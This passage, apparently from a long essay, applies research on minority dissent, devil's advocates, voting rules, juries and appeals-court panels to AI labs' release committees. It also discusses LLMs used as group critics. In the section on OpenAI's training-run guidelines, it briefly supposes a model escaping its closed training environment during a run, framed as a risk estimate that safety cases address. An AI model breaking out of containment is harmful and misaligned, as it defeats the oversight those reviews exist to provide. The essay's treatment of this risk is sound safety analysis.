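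Participants in the first study also kept more and more for themselves as the rounds went on when one subordinate always flattered them, even though the other two gave honest ratings. An executive who wants to launch may likewise need only one colleague to say that the tests are fine.

The critic's advantage is partly a result of the experiment's design. The two pleasant subordinates gave good ratings whatever the participant did, so their ratings contained almost no information about the participant's behaviour. Participants who wanted to know whether they were being fair had to look at the critic's ratings. But people who support a real launch have reasons, some of them good. Participants could also respond to criticism by giving up a few points in the next round, which is much easier than postponing a product.

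The critic's effect depended heavily on whether they shared the participant's school or political party. Business students responded to a critic from their own school but not detectably to one from another school, and Democrats responded to a Democrat but not detectably to a Republican. The third study was the first to let participants give each subordinate a different amount. A critical Democrat received about as much as the uncritical Democrats in the same group, but a critical Republican received an average of 10.9 points, compared with 17.7 for the uncritical Democrats.

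Beasley's lesson in *Breaking Conformity*, that voicing concerns is "not as risky as you may think", is too reassuring as general advice. Oc and colleagues warn against concluding much from the lack of a significant penalty in their study, where participants had no future relationship with the subordinates and couldn't block anyone's promotion. They also cite a 1989 study of 161 whistleblowers in which only 5 percent reported no retaliation. Whistleblowing is more confrontational than objecting in a meeting, so the risk to an internal dissenter is probably between these two findings.

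### Executives with a launch date

None of these experiments involved people who had spent months preparing a product and would lose money or prestige by delaying it. Self-interest seems to affect whose arguments people examine closely. In Martin and Hewstone (2003), participants in Britain read an argument for a single European currency, which they expected to be bad for them personally, and thought harder about it when it came from a majority. When the argument was for legalising voluntary euthanasia, which did not threaten their interests, they thought harder about it when it came from a minority. Postponing a launch would go against executives' interests, so they may consider a lone objector's argument less carefully than the slide experiments suggest.

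Members of a real committee may also be competing with one another. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that group members often have competitive incentives, whereas researchers have usually studied hidden profiles among people who are trying to cooperate. A product manager who knows about a fault may keep quiet because disclosing it would help a rival team's model launch first, and a colleague's disagreement can't bring out a fact that the manager wants to hide.

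An executive may also have promised the launch date to customers or investors. Swaab, Phillips and Schaerer (2016), in *Secret conversation opportunities facilitate minority influence in virtual groups*, note that members of a majority are often reluctant to change their minds in front of others. Laboratory participants who changed their minds about a slide only had to say a different colour next time, whereas an executive would have to explain the reversal to everyone who had heard the promise.

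On the other hand, colleagues at a lab can spend days on an objection, run a new test and call in someone who knows more. Moscovici's participants could only look at the slide again, and his confederates were wrong. A correct dissenter with time and evidence should do better than 8 percent, but no experiment shows how much better, or how much evidence it takes to outweigh the drawbacks of a week's delay.

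### What makes one person more persuasive

Consistency works best when colleagues can see a principle behind it. In a 1974 variation on the slide experiment, Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki had two confederates say "green" for bright slides and "green-blue" for dim ones, or the reverse. These confederates seemed more confident and had more influence than confederates who said "green" every time. A reviewer who objects to every launch may seem stubborn, but one who approves models that have been tested with the tools their users will have, and objects to the rest, is applying a standard that colleagues can predict and meet.

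The dissenter can also be flexible about the remedy while holding firm on the problem. Gabriel Mugny gave people political texts from minority groups that took the same positions but differed in tone. Some texts were "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while others were only "rather" in favour on some themes. The milder texts generally changed more of people's openly stated opinions, and readers thought both kinds equally consistent. Some studies have found that dogmatic minorities push people in the opposite direction. A security engineer can therefore insist that a safeguard fails and still accept a repair or a smaller first release.

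A dissenter's influence also depends on their reputation. The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that people build up "idiosyncrasy credit" by being competent and meeting the group's expectations, and use it up when they depart from those expectations. In an experiment he published in 1960, groups followed a competent confederate's suggestions more readily if the confederate had respected the group's procedures before starting to break them. By this reasoning, someone who has helped several models launch safely can oppose the next launch with less risk to their standing than a newcomer can.

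Hollander's advice partly conflicts with Moscovici's, since a person who goes along at first is not being consistent. A dissenter can avoid most of the conflict by earning credit through good work and ordinary cooperation, without approving launches they think are unsafe. Saving credit for a more important fight is risky because it gives a cautious person a respectable reason to stay silent every time.

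A newcomer or outside adviser has less credit with the group. In *Norm violators as threats and opportunities*, Levine and Marques observe that most research on people who break a group's norms assumes they harm the group, and that other members therefore try to stop or punish them. It may help an outsider to start with a shared aim, such as avoiding a launch the company would have to reverse.

Expertise also helps a dissenter. Latane and Wolf treat a person's influence as the product of their strength (which includes status and ability), their closeness to the listener in space or time, and the number of people on their side. If that is right, expertise can partly make up for being alone. It also makes it harder for colleagues to dismiss an objection as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Mugny used a line-judging task like Asch's, in which a minority normally had some private influence on participants.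 That influence disappeared when he told participants that the task involved optical illusions, which let them assume the minority had fallen for one. A biologist can expect a better hearing when objecting to a biology test than to a cybersecurity test, and should probably ask a security engineer to check an objection to the cybersecurity test before raising it.

New facts help because they give colleagues something to examine other than the dissenter, but colleagues may not judge them fairly. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that members of a majority were more biased than members of a minority towards new facts that supported their existing preference. A dissenter can reduce this bias by circulating a new fact before anyone has stated a preference, along with whatever colleagues need to reproduce it.

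When a dissenter wins over one colleague, the dissenting side gains a member and the majority loses one. In a committee of seven, one against six becomes two against five. If each side's influence grows with the square root of its size, the dissenting side's influence relative to the majority's rises from about 0.41 to 0.63, an increase of more than half. These figures are only an illustration, because they assume that everyone is equally persuasive and that Latane and Wolf's disputed formula is right.

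The dissenter may find it easier to win that colleague over in private. Swaab and colleagues ran experiments with online group discussions in which members either could or could not message each other secretly. Majority members paid more attention to a minority's arguments when private messages were possible, provided the arguments contained facts the others didn't have. In live discussions, groups with that option also made better decisions. The researchers think majority members felt less in control once they realised others might be talking privately. A dissenter at a lab may do best to start by messaging someone who can check the new fact and would be willing to report the result at the meeting.

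## Authentic dissent compared with an assigned devil's advocate

If nobody on a release committee disagrees, or the one person who does says nothing, the organisation can appoint someone to argue the other side. The Catholic Church began doing this in 1587, when it appointed a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. A lab could do it for every launch. The critic would not get a reputation as a troublemaker, because everyone would know that the criticism was part of the job, but colleagues may take the critic less seriously for the same reason.

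### The same arguments, sincere or assigned

Charlan Nemeth had doubted for years that a devil's advocate could replace a real dissenter, and in 2001 she and her colleagues published two experiments on the question. She describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges, from at most $75,000 to more than $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that people wanted to award little in this case, and every participant favoured less than $150,000.

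The messages on each participant's screen came from a script. Two of the other three people always seemed to agree with the participant. The third agreed in some groups and argued for a high award in others. The dissenter's arguments were always the same, but participants were told either that they reflected the dissenter's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

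Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. The researchers noted which side each thought favoured, and whether it was the participant's own or paraphrased from something they had read. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of the low award they already preferred. Nemeth's group calls this bolstering, because the criticism led people to defend their first view instead of questioning it.

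An executive might likewise come out of a staged debate more certain about launching. However, Nemeth compares the devil's advocate only with a sincere dissenter on this point, and doesn't report whether people bolstered their views less when everyone agreed. The experiment is good evidence that a devil's advocate is a poor replacement for a real dissenter, but weaker evidence that appointing a devil's advocate does harm.

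Perhaps the devil's advocate failed only because participants didn't know what that person really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with groups of four who discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same comments every time. In one condition, she held a different view from the others. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and participants either didn't know her own view, knew that she agreed with them, or knew that she believed what she was arguing.

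The participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions, regardless of whether participants knew the advocate's real view or what that view was.

The most revealing comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who believed her own case. They held the same view and used the same words, and everyone in both conditions knew what they believed. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the role. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone they know is playing a role, because no argument can persuade that person to change position. If she is right, a lab that announces a real sceptic as the devil's advocate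 for a launch may waste much of that person's influence.

The second experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people listed, not whether a group made the right decision. The critic also followed a fixed script. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of sincerity, but it meant the critic could not answer questions, look things up or discover new faults, which is much of what a good critic does at work.

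### Looking for evidence against a favourite

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, who were more like the members of a release committee. The researchers formed groups of three in which either all the members favoured the same option or two favoured one option and the third favoured another. Some groups also used a devil's advocate, so the researchers could compare the effects of real and contrived disagreement.

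Researchers measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did. Members' confidence explained an important part of the result, presumably because people see little reason to look for contrary evidence when everyone agrees with them, and a devil's advocate can read out objections without making anyone less sure.

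The same bias could affect a release committee when it chooses which further tests to order. Members who are confident that a model is safe may order a test they expect it to pass, while a member who really doubts its safety has more reason to ask for one it might fail. But the experiment is about what evidence people look for, and a committee can still misjudge good evidence after finding it.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey created real disagreement by choosing who was in each group, so nobody had to pretend. A lab could copy this by privately asking possible reviewers whether they would launch, and giving one who would not a place on the panel. The Catholic Church did something similar after it abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her.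 Church officials listened and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he still made them examine the evidence more carefully, though nobody can check that.

This approach needs at least one qualified person who disagrees. It also lets managers weaken the process by choosing the mildest sceptic available.

### When an appointed critic is better than none

Research on business strategy is more favourable to the devil's advocate. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy did better than plain expert advice. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe this as a finding about individuals, who made better judgements after exposure to a devil's advocate than without one.

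In some of these experiments, participants received the devil's advocate's criticism as prepared material rather than from a colleague in a discussion. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), participants read about a company and recommended strategies for it. Some received the usual analysis and proposals from staff experts. Others received a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical inquiry, which sets a rival plan against the first one. All of this material was written or videotaped. A participant in such an experiment can use a criticism to improve a plan without wondering whether a colleague means it.

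Some of the early evidence also came from artificial tasks. Schweiger and colleagues note that much of the research comparing devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry asked people to learn how several cues predict an outcome. The findings conflicted. Their own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material might matter, so they questioned whether earlier researchers had applied the two methods properly. This weakens claims about which method is better more than it weakens the general case for criticising a plan.

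*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports a more recent experiment on groups. Each team worked on a hidden profile, a problem whose key facts are split among the members. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more affective conflict (personal friction), which could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink when the right answer is harder to uncover, and they recommend the method only for teams that already handle criticism well. The friction matters to a lab because the people who argue over a safeguard may then have to build it together.

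These results mostly fit with Nemeth's because the researchers made different comparisons. Schwenk and Waddell's team asked whether an appointed critic is better than no critic, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt's team mainly asked whether an appointed critic is as good as a sincere dissenter. An appointed critic can be better than no critic but not as good as a sincere dissenter.

Nemeth's devil's advocates did not help people find more solutions, while those in the other experiments improved judgements or decisions. The different tasks may explain the different results. A criticism that exposes a weak assumption can help someone judge a plan without helping them invent a new one. When team members each hold different facts, a critic's question may also prompt someone to mention a fact that nobody else knew, and that fact is equally useful whether or not the critic is sincere. Nemeth's participants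 had no unshared facts to uncover.

If this explanation is right, an appointed critic will help most when a committee doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model. A critic who repeats objections that executives have already considered and rejected will probably achieve little.

### OpenAI's dissenting report

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning runs, not releases, that include a form of assigned dissent. A run can be dangerous long before any customer uses the model, for example if the model breaks out of the closed computer environment where it trains. The team therefore has to write a safety case covering how it trains, contains and monitors the model.

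According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second team member then writes a dissenting report. This person looks for weaknesses in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI said it was still putting these recommendations into practice and expected to revise them.

Suppose the training team thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will escape during the run, while the report's writer puts it at 1 in 50. The team has to explain the twentyfold difference, not just reply that it has considered the writer's concerns, and the leaders can see which assumption causes it. The writer may know about a weakness in the containment software, or may have misunderstood how it works.

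The independent assessment brings the report closer to authentic dissent, because the writer has to say what they believe and not only what someone could argue. It also helps when every safety case gets a dissenting report, and colleagues therefore learn nothing from the fact that a report contains objections. They can still learn from a high risk estimate by a writer who usually gives low ones, but only if the writer is free to conclude that the run is safe.

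The required response makes the criticism harder to ignore. In Nemeth's experiments, participants could privately dismiss the devil's advocate. OpenAI's training team has to put its reasons in writing, and someone can later check whether they were good. The team could still use its response to defend its first view more elaborately, especially since it finishes the safety case before the report arrives.

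In other ways, writing the report is an assigned role. Everyone knows that the process requires the writer to object, and the writer may privately think the run is fine. In the second 2001 experiment, an advocate who believed her case still had no detectable effect on people's solutions, so an honest risk estimate may not be enough to make colleagues rethink. But unlike Nemeth's accomplice, the writer could find a fault that the training team has missed, if given enough time and access. A writer whose promotion depends on the training team's manager has a reason to find only small faults.

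In her interview with Schlitz, Nemeth praised a written exercise used by the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After choosing a stock to buy, its staff spend several days writing a memo against the decision, and they have to defend the memo under questioning. She called this "about as close as you could get" to having a real dissenter. This is her opinion, not an experimental result, and she says the exercise helps by stimulating the thinking of the people who write the memo. At OpenAI, the second team member would get most of that benefit. To copy Finchwood more closely, a lab would ask the person who most wants to release the model to write the case against releasing it.

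A lab could require the same kind of report before a release. The report would then have to cover misuse by customers as well as what the model might do by itself.

### Language models as critics

People find it hard to argue well for something they don't believe, and they can strain relationships with colleagues by constantly opposing them. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) gives these as reasons to let an AI system play devil's advocate instead. It cites a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which groups predicted risks while a language model challenged their conclusions. The groups examined the information more carefully, and the model could improve their decisions under some conditions.

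A language model might also protect someone with a real objection by presenting the objection as its own. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee and Kim, 2025) proposed such a system in the hope that it would make people feel safer. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) then tested the idea on 96 people in South Korea.

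In each group, three "seniors" and one "junior" discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Their instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. The juniors also believed that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI wrote its own counterarguments and posted one after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The juniors then rated their experience from 1 to 7.

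| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also passed on the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The juniors felt less marginalised when the AI made its own arguments, and one said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But they felt less safe and more marginalised when it passed on their objections. Only the junior knew that the AI could do this, so the seniors didn't know that any of its messages came from a person. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The juniors then watched the others ignore arguments that the juniors themselves had made.

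The private channel thus had the opposite problem to a devil's advocate, because someone held the objection but it looked as though nobody did. A lab that wants to keep an objector anonymous should at least tell the committee that the objection came from a member of staff. The committee would then know that somebody disagreed, which gives up some secrecy, but colleagues would have more reason to take the objection seriously.

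Groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80 percent of the time. This suggests that the juniors felt better about the AI's counterarguments without gaining much power. It doesn't show that the groups decided badly, because the tasks had no correct answer. Each AI condition had only 12 juniors, and they had adopted their views for the experiment. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports similar reactions from 48 people in 12 groups, but some of its interview quotations are nearly identical to the larger study's, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

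There is better evidence on whether an AI critic helps groups find the right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a university teacher. For each of three candidates, every member knew four facts that the whole group shared and two that nobody else knew. A language model followed the online discussion without knowing who the best candidate was. It could summarise what people had said, encourage quiet members, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It wrote to everyone in some groups and to each member privately in others.

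All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 percent) without the AI and in 26 of 46 (57 percent) with it, whether its messages were public or private. The improvement is large, but the experiment was small, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the devil's advocate, because the AI also gave summaries and encouragement. Groups with the AI were also more likely to finish unanimously, and a group counted as correct only if all its members chose the best candidate, so some of the benefit may have come from helping people agree. In Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues' *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment with 281 groups, a language model led people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. That model did not play devil's advocate, but the groups were also larger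 and had a different task, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the devil's advocate either.

The groups in the hiring experiment also disagreed from the start, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. Córdova and colleagues did not test the situation in which a lab would most want a devil's advocate, when everyone already favours launching. Their participants were strangers who each stood to gain only a $1.50 bonus for a correct choice. A lab that used its own model as the critic would also have to consider whether the model shares the faults it is supposed to find.

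### What to assign

The evidence favours a written critique over a colleague who argues the opposite case in a meeting. The writer should be a named person who has access to the test results, has enough time to check them and is required to give their own estimate of the risk. The launch team should have to answer in writing. No experiment has tested this whole combination. The best reason to expect it to work is that it can uncover missing facts and weak assumptions, which colleagues can check without deciding whether the writer is sincere. A language model can add counterarguments with little effort early on, when the team can still act on a good one.

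A report from an assigned devil's advocate is much less likely to change the mind of an executive who already knows the objections and wants to launch. For that, a lab needs someone who actually thinks the launch is a mistake. It can give that person a seat on the committee and ask for their own opinion, without calling them a devil's advocate.

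## What one vote is worth under majority, unanimity and veto

A dissenter who has persuaded nobody still has a vote and, in some organisations, a veto. The value of either depends on the decision rule, and simple arithmetic shows how much the rules differ.

### When a single vote decides

Suppose five people vote on a release and the majority wins. One dissenter's vote changes the outcome only if the other four split two against two. If each of those four independently backs release with probability 0.9, the chance of an even split is 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or 4.86 percent. (The 6 is the number of ways to pick which two back it.)

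The dissenter's vote counts for more if a release needs more approvals. The table keeps the same four colleagues and changes only the rule.

| Approvals needed | Release fails if the dissenter objects | Release fails if the dissenter approves | Difference the dissenter makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.2% | 0.4% | 4.9 points |
| 4 of 5 | 34.4% | 5.2% | 29.2 points |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 34.4% | 65.6 points |

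Under unanimity every member has a veto, so one objection always blocks a proposal. That objection changes the outcome unless another member would have objected anyway.

Under majority rule, a lone objector's vote is usually less likely to be decisive in a bigger committee. If each colleague's chance of opposing release stays the same, one vote is decisive 18 percent of the time in a committee of three and 0.5 percent of the time in a committee of nine. One vote is decisive much more often when colleagues are divided. In a committee of five, if each of the other four members is as likely to oppose release as to back it, the chance that they split evenly and leave the fifth vote to decide rises to 37.5 percent. On a body that only advises, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, even a winning vote is not binding.

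### The price of adding vetoes

Adding veto holders stops more unsafe models, but it also stops more safe ones. Let *d* be the chance that a veto holder objects to an unsafe model, and *a* the chance that they object to a safe one. A model is released only if no holder objects. If *n* holders judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n* for an unsafe model and 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n* for a safe one. The table uses *d* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.05.

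| Veto holders | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 22.6% |

Each extra veto holder catches fewer additional unsafe models than the one before, but adds nearly as many needless stops. Suppose 5 of every 100 models that a lab wants to release are unsafe. Adding a second veto holder then causes between three and four needless stops for each extra unsafe model caught. A third causes about seven, and a fourth about 13.

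Whether 13 needless stops are too many depends on how disruptive each stop is and what the veto prevents. If each stop means two more weeks of testing, 13 are worth accepting to prevent the release of a model that helps someone start an epidemic, but not to prevent the release of a chatbot that sometimes gives rude answers.

### Reviewers who rely on the same report

All of this assumes that the veto holders make their mistakes independently, but at a lab they may all read the same test report. If the testers never gave the model the tools a real attacker would use, they may all trust the same misleading score.

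In the extreme case, the three veto holders always err together. Either all of them object to an unsafe model or none does, so the chance of stopping it falls from 87.5 percent to the 50 percent that a single holder would give. The chance of needlessly stopping a safe model also falls, from 14.3 percent to 5 percent.

Partial dependence is more realistic and reduces the value of extra vetoes almost as much. Suppose the report reveals the danger in 60 percent of cases, and each reader then notices it five times in six. Each veto holder still objects to half of all unsafe models, as before, but three holders together now stop only 59.7 percent of them. Adding more readers could never raise the figure above 60 percent, because nobody can notice what the report leaves out. A lab in this position would gain more from a second set of tests by different people than from a fourth veto holder reading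 the first set.

### One approval or several

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) study the same trade-off in firms. They compare two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one person approves it and passes it up to another, who also approves it. In a polyarchy, people decide separately, so a project that one person rejects can still go ahead if another accepts it.

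With two reviewers who have the same error rates as the veto holders above, a hierarchy approves 90 percent of safe models and 25 percent of unsafe ones. A polyarchy approves 99.8 percent of safe models but also 75 percent of unsafe ones. A hierarchy makes more sense when bad projects are common or do a lot of harm, and a polyarchy when the main danger is rejecting good ones.

A lab that gives each reviewer a veto works like a hierarchy, but the industry as a whole is closer to a polyarchy because one company's refusal does not bind the others. Suppose three labs each build a similar unsafe model, and each has three independent veto holders who together stop it 87.5 percent of the time. The probability that all three labs hold back is 0.875³, or 67 percent, so there is a one in three chance that at least one lab releases its model, even though every lab's process looks strict. A dissenter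 can therefore stop a release at one lab without preventing the harm, and executives know this when they weigh an objection.

An organisation can also choose a rule between a majority vote and a veto for everyone. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the number of members who must agree as a choice, and weighs the benefit of more reviews against their cost. For example, a lab could have five independent reviewers and stop a release when any two of them object. With the error rates used above, this stops 81 percent of unsafe models and only 2.3 percent of safe ones. Compared with giving three people a veto each, this rule stops slightly fewer unsafe models and about a sixth as many safe ones.

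This rule requires two more reviewers, and a lone dissenter can no longer stop a release. The best rule for a lab may therefore be one that gives a single person less power. But such a rule works only if the second doubter speaks up, and the experiments on silence give some reason to think they may not.

### Voting against your own evidence

In 1998 the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that a unanimity rule can change how people vote, as well as how their votes are counted. They wrote about juries, but their reasoning applies to any group in which one objection is enough to block a decision.

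Suppose five reviewers each run a separate test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and that safe and unsafe models are equally common. One reviewer gets a bad result. If release requires unanimous approval, this reviewer's vote matters only if the other four approve. If those four vote according to their own results, all four results must have been good. Each good result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by four, and the bad result divides them by four. The combined odds are 64 to 1, or a 98.5 percent chance that the model is safe. Unless the reviewer wants more certainty than that, the sensible vote is to approve, despite the bad result.

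But every reviewer with a bad result can reason in the same way. An approval then no longer shows that a test went well, and the committee may unanimously release a model that several tests had flagged. In the voting model's equilibrium, where no voter could do better by voting differently, people sometimes vote against their own evidence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) summarises the result that juries required to be unanimous convict more innocent people and acquit more guilty ones than juries under many other rules.

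Coughlan then adds mistrials and discussion among the jurors, both features of real trials. With either one, he finds that jurors can often do best by voting on their own evidence, and that unanimity then makes fewer errors than the alternatives. His result seems the better guide to a lab, where reviewers can write down their own judgement and then share their results.

The 1998 argument still describes a real temptation. Even someone who knows no game theory can assume that four competent colleagues would have noticed if something were wrong. The more signatures a release form has, the easier it is for each signer to rely on the others.

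### Jurors who could block a verdict

Most American criminal juries have to be unanimous, so a single juror can block a verdict. The resulting hung jury leaves the case undecided and lets the prosecution try again, which resembles delaying a release more than cancelling it.

In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel surveyed judges about 3,576 jury trials. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report in *The Hung Jury* that 5.5 percent of these juries hung. In a smaller sample of 48 hung juries, 42 percent had only one or two holdouts by the final vote. But few of those holdouts seem to have started out alone. Kalven and Zeisel concluded from interviews with jurors about their first ballots that a holdout needed "companionship at the beginning of the deliberations". They had very few cases to go on, but Asch's subjects also found it easier to resist a majority after one other person had done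 so.

Dissenters win the others over less often than they get a majority of them to hear the case. Kalven and Zeisel estimated that a minority reverses the majority in about one case in ten. The National Center for State Courts later studied 382 felony trials in four urban courts and found similar results. On the first vote, 89 juries had a strong majority for conviction, and 11 of them went on to acquit. Another 71 had a strong majority for acquittal, and 3 of them went on to convict.

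These figures don't measure how often a lone dissenter succeeds. Abramson (2007) notes in *Anger at Angry Jurors* that a "strong majority" may not mean eleven against one. About four in ten jurors said their first vote came in the middle of deliberations or later, by which time a dissenter might already have changed several minds. The figures could therefore overstate or understate what one person achieves.

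The same trials provide better evidence on whether people use a veto they already have. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires in which about 3,500 of the jurors said what verdict they would have given if deciding alone. Depending on how the researchers defined the jury's verdict, between 38 and 54 percent of juries had at least one member who would have decided differently.

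About three quarters of these jurors did not block a verdict they disagreed with, though they could have. Of the 167 who privately favoured acquittal while the majority wanted to convict, 59 (35 percent) held out and hung the jury. Of the 184 who favoured conviction while the majority wanted to acquit, only 23 (12.5 percent) did. Those who gave in were more likely to say that they had too little time to express their views and that they had found it hard to decide.

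The question was somewhat ambiguous. Some jurors may have reported what they thought before the discussion, or what they would have done if they hadn't had to follow the judge's instructions on the law. Others may have given up their objection in return for a compromise on the charges. Even so, it would be surprising if reviewers at a lab used their vetoes more freely than jurors do, because reviewers have to keep working with their colleagues and jurors don't have to work together again after the trial.

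The gap between 35 and 12.5 percent may reflect the burden of proof. A juror who wants to acquit needs only a reasonable doubt, while one who wants to convict has to claim near certainty. If so, reviewers at a lab would probably use their vetoes more often where the developers have the burden of proof.

### What unanimity does to the discussion

At the time of Kalven and Zeisel's study, Oregon and Louisiana accepted non-unanimous verdicts, and their juries deadlocked about half as often as those in other states. But Hans and colleagues warn against treating a majority verdict as a unanimous one minus the holdouts. Research on jury deliberation shows that juries assess the evidence less thoroughly when they don't need everyone's agreement.

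Supreme Court Justice William Douglas explained why in a 1972 dissent. Once enough jurors agree, they do not need to keep listening to the one or two who disagree, even if those jurors could have persuaded them. Under unanimity, as Abramson puts it, eleven jurors cannot outvote the twelfth and have to persuade everyone. A veto therefore gives a dissenter time and attention as well as the power to block. For a release decision, the time and attention may matter more, since a committee that has to answer an objection may find that the objection is right.

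A veto can also remove the holder's reason to argue. The legal writer Jeffrey Rosen described four trials in Washington in which a single juror blocked a conviction and, in his telling, barely took part in the discussion. One clipped coupons, and another put on earphones. Abramson treats these stories as anecdotes, and they don't show how holdouts usually behave. But they do suggest an easy safeguard, which is to count a veto only if the holder gives written reasons and says what evidence would remove the objection.

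### One judge against two

US federal appeals courts show what a dissenter can do without a veto, since two of the three judges hearing a case can decide it. The courts assign judges to panels at random, so researchers can compare panels that differ only by chance. Researchers use the party of the president who appointed a judge as a rough guide to the judge's politics.

In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) studied politically contested areas of law, such as sex discrimination and environmental regulation. Overall, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51 percent of the time and Republican appointees 38 percent. The last column of the table shows how often each kind of panel would reach a liberal decision if its members voted independently at those rates.

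| Panel | Liberal rulings | Expected from independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 32% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% | 38% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% | 45% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 51% |

The comparison only partly supports the large disciplining effect that Sunstein and colleagues see from a single judge of the other party. A lone Democratic appointee raises the share of liberal rulings by five points, no more than the change of one vote would explain, while a lone Republican appointee lowers it by eleven points, nearly double the expected change. The expected figures are rough, because the judges' average rates already include any influence from colleagues, and judges who hear the same case tend to agree about its facts.

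The judges' individual votes are better evidence of influence. In most of the areas studied, the party of a judge's two colleagues predicted that judge's vote at least as well as the judge's own party did. Much of this was the majority influencing the minority. In some areas, a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees voted as conservatively as a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic ones. The lone judge may have been persuaded by the others, decided that a dissent wasn't worth the trouble, or traded a vote for a more moderate opinion. On abortion and capital punishment, the judges seem to have voted their own convictions regardless of their colleagues.

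An outnumbered judge has the most influence when an established rule supports their position. Cross and Tiller's *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* examined how the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied the *Chevron* doctrine between 1991 and 1995. The doctrine, then in force, told courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. When it required the judges in the majority to uphold a policy their party would probably dislike, panels of three judges from the same party followed it 33 percent of the time (7 of 21). Panels with one judge from the other party followed it 62 percent of the time (47 of 76).

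The lone judge could not outvote the majority in those 76 cases. Cross and Tiller think such a judge acts as a whistleblower who can expose the majority for ignoring the law. *Whistleblowing in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014) notes that a published dissent is associated with a higher chance of review by the full appeals court. But higher courts review few cases, so Cross and Tiller also suspect a simpler effect, that the majority can no longer pretend to follow the rule once the lone judge points out that they are bending it.

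The 33 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on only 21 cases. The researchers also had to infer from the parties in each case which outcome counted as liberal. Cohen's later study, *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (2025), links panel membership to outcomes far more widely, in types of cases that make up about 90 percent of some 640,000 decisions. That does not settle why panel membership matters. *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, by Linkous and Tiller, defends the whistleblower explanation against a critic.

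If the explanation is right, a lab reviewer without a veto should look for a relevant company rule before arguing about risk. A reviewer who says "The framework requires this test and we haven't run it" is in a similar position to the lone judge with the doctrine on their side. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer usually has neither a federal judge's life tenure nor the ability to publish a dissent.

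### A veto for every reviewing group

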